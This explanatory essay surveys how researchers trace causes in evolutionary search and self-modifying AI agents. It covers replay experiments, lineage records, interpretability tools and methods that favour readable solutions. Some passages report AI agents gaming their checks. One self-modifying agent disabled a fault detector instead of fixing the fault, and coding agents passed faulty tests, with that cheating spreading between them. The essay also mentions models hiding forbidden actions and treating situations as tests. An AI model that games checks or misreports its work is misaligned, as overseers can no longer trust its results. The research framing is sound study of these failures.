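Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, ran replay experiments on a simple programming task, classifying a number as small, large or neither. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs for up to 200 generations. Only three populations found a perfect solution, while 529 never passed more than 75% of the training cases. They had not stored detailed histories, so they reran the three successful populations with the same seeds and saved every generation. They then ran 100 replays from each generation up to the one in which the solution had appeared.

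In one population, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success barely changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40%, while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, nearly every replay from that point succeeded, although the original run took another 18 generations to find the solution. Someone reading a log of the scores would probably have identified generation 28 as the breakthrough and missed the change at generation 39.

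The lineage did not show the cause either. Ferguson and Lalejini found no mutation at generation 39 in the dominant line of descent. The important event presumably happened elsewhere in the population. It may have been a change in which programs were common, but the replays could not identify it. A lineage record that follows only the ancestors of the final program can therefore omit the cause.

In another population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% at a point where the dominant line had gained two mutations. The next step would be to build two versions of the program, each with only one of the mutations, and replay evolution from both. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay, because it starts from a state that never existed. They did not run it here, but they describe an earlier Avida study that traced a similar jump to one harmful mutation. That mutation raised the chance of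 evolving a form of learning by 64 percentage points, 26 steps before the mutation that completed the ability.

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a similar test for the safety of open-ended search. They suggested running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies end up in much the same place, the cause of the outcome should lie before the split, because the outcome was largely settled by then. If they diverge widely, later chance events matter more.

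*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) describes a test of this kind in Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of moving, lifelike patterns. The researchers picked 15 saved states from each of ten runs, continued each state three times, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the resulting images differed.

How much history matters varies from system to system. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) put 914 different self-copying programs into one Avida population and repeated the competition 200 times. In more than half of those runs, the winner descended from one of the three fittest programs. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the programs that solved a given task came from different ancestral groups in different runs. When the researchers hard-wired copying instead of letting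 it evolve, the same group produced the solution in most runs.

Computing time is the main limit on replays. Ferguson and Lalejini ran roughly 37,000 of them to study three populations, which was feasible because their programs were tiny. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, takes about two weeks. Replaying it 100 times from each of its 80 iterations would take about 150 years if the replays ran one after another.

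Researchers can save time by replaying from a few widely spaced points and then looking more closely wherever the chance of success changes. They may miss a rise that soon reverses, and in the third population the chance did fall substantially at times. Fewer replays also make the estimates less precise. If the true chance is 40%, an estimate from ten replays has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

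### A false improvement in a self-modifying agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a good lineage record. Its archive links each coding agent to its parent, and Zhang and colleagues also kept the code changes, prompts and test results. This record let them trace the best agent back to the original. Two agents in that line, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues take these dips as evidence that a search should keep agents that are not immediately better. They may be right, but the dips are weaker evidence than the harmful mutations in Avida. They tested most agents on 60 tasks or fewer. With 60 tasks, a score near 40% can have a standard deviation of up to about six points between repeated tests, so a small dip might be noise. To find out whether a change that lowered the score was needed later, someone would have to remove it from the final agent, as Lenski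 and colleagues did with the mutation before EQU.

The record was more clearly useful in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues had the system correct a fault in its own agents. The underlying language model sometimes wrote as though it had run a tool when it had not. An automatic check scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. After 150 iterations, one agent scored a perfect 2 and another scored 1.67.

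The agent with the perfect score had needed only two modifications. When the researchers read them, they found that the second had stopped the check from detecting the fault without fixing it. The agent that scored 1.67 had made real progress. The agents could not access the checking code while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of false improvement was more common when agents had access.

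The false improvement was easy to trace because the lineage record contained the exact change and there were only two changes to read. But nothing in the score indicated a problem, so someone had to be suspicious enough to check the record. Finding such a change would take much longer in a lineage of dozens of modifications, especially if the trick depended on several of them together.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the part of the program that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Some newer systems have fewer restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit their own modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a third, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task. An engineer can trace a failure in such a system only if something outside the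 agent's control saves each version of the agent, along with the version of the modification procedure that produced it.

### When the cause lies between agents

Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the agent that failed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents' instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to work around the tests. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. When agents based on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

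Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each round, an agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

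An engineer who tested one of these agents alone would usually fail to reproduce the fault, because the fault comes from what the agent has read. Nothing in the agent itself is broken, and it has the same weights and instructions as all the others.

The comparison between 44% and 2% does not prove this by itself, because agents with cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds and may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Better evidence comes from smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the team's shared record contained no accepted cheat, 86% when it contained one, and 94% when it contained three.

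These figures also show why it can be hard to blame a particular agent. Suppose an agent sees three accepted cheats and then cheats. Removing any one of the three would have made little difference, since seeing one cheat is nearly as likely to lead an agent to cheat as seeing three. A test that removed them one at a time would therefore make all three seem unimportant, just as knocking out single instructions in Avida missed the redundant ones.

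Vaid traced some of the cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In teams that had this sentence and started with an empty record, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before any could have seen a teammate's cheat. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence.

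It was hard to predict which repairs would work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated when it had. Starting again with a fresh agent seemed to help more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. Fresh agents given only the old agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

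The effect also depended on the problem and the model. On a second network problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one model in the networks, so the study shows that cheating can spread between agents but not how often it does in practice.

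After a real incident, it is difficult to measure how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where a swarm of agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged the cheating without being the original cause. The foundation concludes that it is not yet clear how strongly the cheating spread between agents. A full log would show which agent read which message, but not what each agent would have done without reading it.

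### Interpretability tools and invented architectures

Interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what is happening inside a model, could shorten many of these investigations. But Ecoffet and colleagues warned that these tools often require manual analysis and suit only particular kinds of neural network. They hoped that open-ended search would invent entirely new architectures, but noted that understanding even a moderately complex one might take enormous effort. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain, which was produced by evolution, another open-ended search.

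The tools have improved a great deal since then. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One network describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry useful information, but nothing directly rewards it for being true or readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped diagnose unwanted behaviours and revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

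Both networks start as copies of the language model under study, so the method relies on that model's ability to write. Evolved circuits and robot controllers cannot write, so researchers would have to build translators for them some other way.

Other current tools depend on the structure of language models in different ways. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The method works layer by layer and averages over positions in a text, so it needs a system with both layers and text positions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work directly with a model's neurons, without extra training or labelled examples. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron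 in the original. This could be very useful for a system that keeps changing, but only while the two versions have matching neurons. If a search adds, removes or rearranges parts, there may be no obvious match.

Even for familiar architectures, researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to explain entire networks in terms of their components to concentrating on work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

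One reason for the change is a growing need to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that investigators may be able to learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

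Evidence from inside a model can be modest, as Vaid's study shows. Agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it. To check this, Vaid measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap. Changing the label and counting how many agents cheated gave much clearer evidence.

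Invented architectures are not yet a serious problem for most self-modifying agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites ordinary Python code around a fixed language model, so people can read the code and use existing tools on the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might retrain the model as well. Ablation and replay should still work on an unfamiliar architecture, because they only require the ability to disable a part or restart a run. People can use these methods to find the part that matters, but may not learn what it does.

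### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Discarding a real mechanism also discards whatever might have developed from it. If Avida had deleted every program whose fitness fell by half, the lineage that Lenski and colleagues studied would have ended before it reached EQU. A rule that kept only agents at least as good as their parents would have cut off the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage at iteration 4. These losses are easy to overlook because the later results never appear. Keeping doubtful artifacts in an archive, without putting them to use, reduces the risk and takes few resources.

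Trusting a false mechanism does more harm the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, because a false improvement can become the parent of many later agents. If Zhang and colleagues had used the agent with the highest score, the original fault would have remained and their check would no longer have detected it. A false explanation of a failure also does harm, because the engineer repairs the wrong part and stops looking for the real cause.

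How sure someone needs to be depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that relying on a mechanism is worth $V$ if it is real and costs $L$ if it is not. With a probability $p$ that it is real, relying on it is worthwhile on average when

$$pV>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L}{V+L}.$$

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the required probability of success is 90%. When someone only wants to study an artifact, a mistake may do little harm, so a much lower probability is enough.

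Reaching 90% confidence that a mechanism is real can be difficult when most candidates are false. Suppose that 20% are real, and that a test passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. A mechanism that passes has only a 69% chance of being real. Passing a second, equally accurate test raises the chance to 95% if the two tests' errors are independent, which they might not be if the second test repeats the first. But requiring both tests rejects 19% of the real mechanisms instead of 10%.

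## Can the search be steered toward solutions people can follow?

Researchers can make readable solutions more likely, but no method guarantees them. The most encouraging evidence comes from Picbreeder, where people bred pictures without a shared goal and the networks that generated them turned out unusually orderly. Other methods penalise connections, restrict the search to program code, or train a network to keep its internal patterns simple. When someone can state exactly what a solution has to do, a computer-checked proof can sometimes substitute for understanding it.

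Of the systems discussed here, Picbreeder is the closest to being open-ended. The evidence on the other methods comes from searches and training runs with fixed goals.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two networks that draw the same skull. Picbreeder's users bred the first. To make the second, the researchers kept the first network's layers and types of neuron, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 training steps the two skulls looked identical. (The researchers had to rearrange Picbreeder's irregular wiring into ordinary layers first, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring in all three attempts.)

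These networks take a point's coordinates and return its colour, so plotting a neuron's value at every point shows everything that neuron does. In the Picbreeder network, the plots become symmetric in an early layer and mostly stay that way. Separate neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of the plots are distinct, and the rest are copies passed unchanged from one layer to the next. In the trained network, the plots are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the final layer.

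A network can get left-right symmetry from a single neuron. One type of neuron in Picbreeder computes a bell curve, $h(x)=2e^{-x^2}-1$, where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the centre. Since $h(-x)=h(x)$, anything the network computes from $h(x)$ and the height $y$ is the same on both sides:

$$F(h(-x),y)=F(h(x),y)\quad\text{for every function } F.$$

Changing $F$ therefore changes both halves of the picture together. A network can also draw each half separately and make them match, but then almost any change will break the symmetry.

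To test this, the researchers ran weight sweeps, gradually changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In a Picbreeder apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, the sweeps produced only meaningless distortions. The researchers chose examples that showed both networks at their best and published all the sweeps so others could check.

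They call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently change together. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea appears once and independent ideas stay separate. An engineer who corrects a fault in a fractured entangled network may have to find every piece involved, and each correction may disturb something else.

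### Objections to the comparison

Drawing one skull is a tiny task, but the researchers argue that the picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so it is comparable to everything a language model could say. The example proves that two networks can behave almost identically on all inputs while being organised very differently inside, though it cannot show how common fractured representations are in large models.

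The paper's main evidence for this is inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The researchers point out that a model can answer everything correctly and still be fractured, as the trained skull shows. They are right, but this also means that good behaviour cannot count against their hypothesis, so settling the question requires looking inside the models.

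The evidence from inside networks is mixed. The paper cites an analysis of a network trained on the board game Othello that had learned a large collection of narrow rules instead of the general ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found orderly structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, but several of these neurons may do the same job in different contexts.

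Another objection is that the networks' order came from human taste, since people like symmetry and may have bred symmetric networks simply by choosing symmetric pictures. The researchers largely agree that taste played a part. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the target, and nothing in that process favored learning symmetry first.

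Picbreeder's algorithm may have helped too, because it starts with small networks and adds to them. But when Woolley and Stanley gave the same algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals, so the algorithm alone was not enough to keep the networks small. It remains unclear whether the important factor was human taste or the absence of a target, since Picbreeder combined both.

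There is also a mathematical objection. The neurons in a layer are only one way of describing its activity, and the trained network might look orderly in another description. If $h$ is the list of neuron values, $W$ the weights that act on it and $R$ any rotation, then

$$Wh=(WR^{\top})(Rh).$$

The network computes the same thing whether we describe it using the features $h$ or the rotated features $Rh$, so each orderly feature might be spread over many neurons.

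The researchers first tried principal component analysis, which rotates the features to align with the directions in which they vary most. The pictures became slightly more orderly but still looked nothing like Picbreeder's. The researchers then changed the weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The Picbreeder skull kept its symmetry and changed in meaningful ways, while the trained skull again became distorted. This answers the objection well, although no sample of directions can rule out every rotation. The researchers also repeated the training with a more conventional type of neuron and got similarly disorganised networks.

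### Skulls and butterflies in later tests

Some of the order remained in a skull bred by models instead of people, which suggests that human taste isn't essential to all of it. The skull came from Earle and colleagues' automated version of Picbreeder, where language models that can see images did the selecting. They changed each weight by up to 1 in either direction and displayed the weights that altered the picture most. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight neatly controlled a mouth or an eye. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* ranks this skull as more orderly than the trained one but less orderly than the one people bred.

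Showing the most damaging changes was a stricter test than picking examples that looked good. However, the researchers studied only one skull, which was cruder than the human one and may have been easier to preserve. It also came from Picbreeder's algorithm, so the algorithm, rather than open-ended selection, may explain most of its advantage over the trained skull. Comparing it with skulls that the same algorithm evolved towards a fixed target would help separate the two explanations.

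Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept Picbreeder's sparse wiring, randomized most of the weights and retrained them. Some of the resulting neuron pictures were symmetric, but this depended heavily on the training settings.

They then looked for suitable wiring without copying Picbreeder's. Their method starts with a trained network and compares the neuron pictures in each layer. When two are very similar, it removes one of the neurons at random, retrains the network and repeats the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neuron pictures were simpler and more symmetric. To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture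 still showed the same object. The score is the proportion of weights that pass:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{weights whose change preserves the object}}{\text{all non-zero weights}}.$$

Three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights, while the new method always scored above zero. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with a few more or fewer layers scored lower.

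The score is rough because it depends on another model's judgement, and because a weight that does nothing would pass. It measures how well the object survives small changes, which is only part of what makes a network readable. The method also worked less well on natural scenes than on Picbreeder's simple objects.

Sheppard and colleagues instead added a preference for regular patterns to the training itself. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. In one version, the autoencoder had to reduce each neuron picture, with 65,536 values, to just two numbers. The main network minimised

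$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the final picture, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the error in reconstructing the neuron pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts. A symmetric or repetitive pattern is easier to reconstruct than an irregular one. The autoencoder learned only from the points it already reconstructed best. Otherwise it might have adapted to the irregular patterns, leaving the main network with less reason to change them.

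When the researchers trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the successful networks had visibly more regular neuron pictures than an ordinary network did, but they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results depended on the random starting weights, and with badly chosen settings, the network could fail to draw the butterfly properly. One successful network also contained many near-duplicate neurons, so its patterns were regular but not fully unified.

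In a second experiment, they used division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 96, and every division except by 0 has an exact whole-number answer. They trained small networks, built like language models, on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With a standard technique for keeping weights small, the median network needed 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the autoencoder cut this to 8,000, though each step takes more computation because the autoencoder must be trained too. In some versions, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also made learning two to three times faster, so part of the benefit may come from forcing the network's activity into fewer dimensions.

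Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original skull comparison, which had suggested that open-ended search might be necessary for orderly networks. The new results make that less likely, but they come from small networks, and the evidence that the butterfly networks are easier to understand consists of pictures that look more regular.

### Putting a price on connections

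Evolution can also favour orderly networks if selection penalises connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this in 2013 by evolving networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The networks had to detect whether each side contained a certain kind of object, so they could process the two sides separately. When the researchers selected only for accuracy, the evolved networks usually mixed the processing of the two sides. When they also penalised connections, the networks became much more modular and adapted faster to new tasks.

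Connecting each of eight pixels to each of eight neurons takes 64 connections. Splitting the network into two separate halves, each connecting four pixels to four neurons, takes 32. If the two designs are equally accurate, a penalty on connections favours the one with separate halves.

The usual measure of modularity divides a network into groups of neurons and compares the connections inside each group with the number expected by chance:

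$$Q=\sum_s\left(\frac{l_s}{L}-\frac{d_s^{\text{in}}\,d_s^{\text{out}}}{L^2}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the total number of connections, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, $d_s^{\text{in}}$ is the number that end in that group, and $d_s^{\text{out}}$ is the number that begin there. A network made of two equal halves with no connections between them has $Q=0.5$.

This measures the wiring, which is only a rough guide to how easily a person can follow what each part does. Do and colleagues' pruning results suggest that the choice of connections matters more than their number. Thompson's tone circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of them influenced the output without any wired path to it. A search that penalized wires would not have penalized that influence, and might even have encouraged it.

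A penalty on connections takes little compute to calculate, but someone has to choose its weight. It will have little effect on the search if the weight is too low, but too high a weight may lead the search to a small network that does the job badly, or remove connections that a later improvement would have needed.

### Searching for programs that people can read

A search over program code at least produces something that people can read line by line. Google uses one such program from AlphaEvolve to assign computing jobs to machines. It gives each machine the score

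$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ and $m$ are the fractions of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two ratios add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when $c=m$, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use similar fractions of both. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4, while one where it needs 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. This helps to avoid leaving machines with spare processors but no memory.

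Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug the rule. If it started sending jobs to unsuitable machines, an engineer could calculate every term by hand.

Mathematicians have learned from evolved programs too. FunSearch looked for large cap sets, collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Its researchers read one of the programs and noticed that the construction treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Cycling the coordinates within any group left the construction unchanged. No one had built this symmetry into the search. The researchers restricted later searches to symmetric constructions and found better ones.

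Whether people learn from a program depends partly on what they ask it to do. In Georgiev and colleagues' search mode, each program only has to improve one particular mathematical object, and the programs were hard to interpret. In their generalizer mode, a program has to work for problems of any size, so it cannot simply store the answer to one case. In this mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction for the Kakeya problem over finite fields, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system then proved the general formula, and a third put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

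Even a short program can be hard to understand, as Herrmann and Pallez found with c14, a four-line packing program. So restricting the search to code lets people analyze the solutions, but the analysis can still be difficult.

Restricting solutions to a language people can follow may reduce performance only slightly, as it did for the evolved programs in *The Price of an Explanation*. But that comparison covers one type of puzzle, and people already had suitable operations for describing it. A restricted language could rule out the best solutions to problems for which nobody has a useful vocabulary yet.

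### Budgets and teaching

A more direct approach is to limit how complicated a solution may be. Genetic programmers already penalise long programs to control bloat, but a budget based on what a person can follow is still only a proposal. The earlier ten-slot example suggests how much a limit might help. Cutting the programs to five slots would reduce the number of equivalent ones from 3,281,250 to

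$$\binom{5}{4}\times 5=25.$$

But length is a poor measure of difficulty, since c14 is hard to follow and would fit within almost any budget. A strict budget could also keep the search from improving. Wolfram's cellular automata needed changes with no immediate effect before they could improve, and a budget that removed everything without an immediate use would stop some of those changes from accumulating. It may be better to let the search use spare material and remove it at the end, as Herrmann and Pallez did with the packing program c12. Whoever removes it then needs enough tests to be sure that it is spare.

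Another proposal is to reward a system for teaching its observers. Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition compares an observer's errors before and after seeing more of the system's history, and the improvement could itself be a score:

$$\text{teaching gain}=\ell(t,T)-\ell(t',T),\qquad t<t'<T.$$

The score would be high if the observer could predict the artifact at time $T$ better after studying the artifacts up to time $t'$ than after studying only those up to $t$. The system would also have to keep producing artifacts the observer could not yet predict, or it could be rewarded for teaching an endless series of trivial lessons.

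People would be slow and expensive observers. Schut and colleagues' four grandmasters worked through only about 100 test puzzles between them, while a search may need to score thousands of candidates. Language models could stand in for people, but they may learn from artifacts that teach a person nothing. Sheppard and colleagues' autoencoder is a simple working version of the idea, because the main network has to produce patterns that a second network can learn. But patterns that an autoencoder can compress may also make no sense to a person.

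### Proofs that nobody has to understand

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a solution is correct. A computer can check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices by multiplying out its 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the right answers, without anyone needing to know why the search found that combination.

A proof checker extends this to claims about infinitely many cases. Someone writes the claim in a formal language, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof in small steps. The checker checks whether each step follows from the accepted rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or an obscure search.

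In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). The result is correct whether or not anyone can follow how the agents reached it.

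However, a checker confirms every step without showing which steps contain the main idea or whether the same method would work on other equations. It also checks only the claim as written. The September result allows an outside force, as the prize problem does, and does not cover the case without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge settled that case with a separate proof in November, which Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. To see what either proof covers, a person still has to read and understand its formal statement.

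For software, writing that statement is often the hard part. One of the tasks Sakana AI used to test its fast graphics programs always had the same constant as its answer, so an evolved program could have ignored its input and still been proved to match the reference. A checker would have accepted the proof because the flaw was in what the task asked for.

Physical devices are also harder to verify, because a proof applies to a model of the device. Thompson and Layzell could show from the tone circuit's logic that a high input always resets it, which supports their conclusion about its long-term behaviour. They could not have proved that it tells the two tones apart, because their model did not include the effect that the circuit uses for timing. When the goal is a picture that looks like a butterfly, or an agent that behaves sensibly, there is no complete statement to prove.

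Proofs can still make diagnosis easier by narrowing where an engineer has to look. If a program with a checked proof misbehaves, and the checker is sound, the cause must lie in the formal statement, the assumptions about the machine, or a part of the system the proof did not cover.

### How much freedom should a search have?

Thompson and Layzell recognised that a search limited to conventional circuits has fewer designs to explore, and that engineers know how to analyse whatever it finds. But they thought such limits might make the search harder, because people design conventional circuits from the top down, and small random changes may rarely improve a circuit of that kind. The unrestricted space may contain better circuits, and circuits that evolution can reach more easily. They also argued that people can learn something new from evolution only if it is free to find designs that engineers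 would not have considered.

Their circuit supports part of this argument. It had no clock and was considerably smaller than a conventional design with the same resources would have been. The gravitational-wave detectors are stronger evidence that people can learn from a free search, since Krenn and colleagues could explain the physics of several designs. In both cases, a search limited to familiar designs would probably have missed what made the results interesting.

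The case for constraining the search has grown stronger since then, at least for software. Herrmann and Pallez's two-parameter packing rule worked better than the more complex evolved programs that inspired it. In Sheppard and colleagues' division experiment, requiring regular patterns made learning faster. These examples are evidence against the assumption that readable solutions always perform worse. They do not show that every task has a readable solution, and the researchers chose tasks that were likely to have some regularity.

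How freely to search therefore depends on what people will do with the result. If they only want a mathematical object or an idea, they can search freely, check what they find and discard the program that produced it. If they intend to run the artifact where a failure would be serious, being able to repair it is probably worth some loss of performance. Often they can search freely and then simplify the result, as with the detectors and c12. But simplifying isn't always enough: Thompson removed everything he could from the tone circuit, and the remaining 32 cells were still mysterious.

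Researchers can also leave the structure free and vary the test conditions instead. If Thompson had scored every candidate on several chips at several temperatures, a circuit could not have succeeded by relying on a quirk of one chip at one temperature. This would have ruled out some of the dependencies that were hardest to trace, though it would not have made the wiring any tidier. It would also have taken longer. With five chips and three temperatures, tested one after another, a search that took two to three weeks would have taken 30 to 45 weeks.
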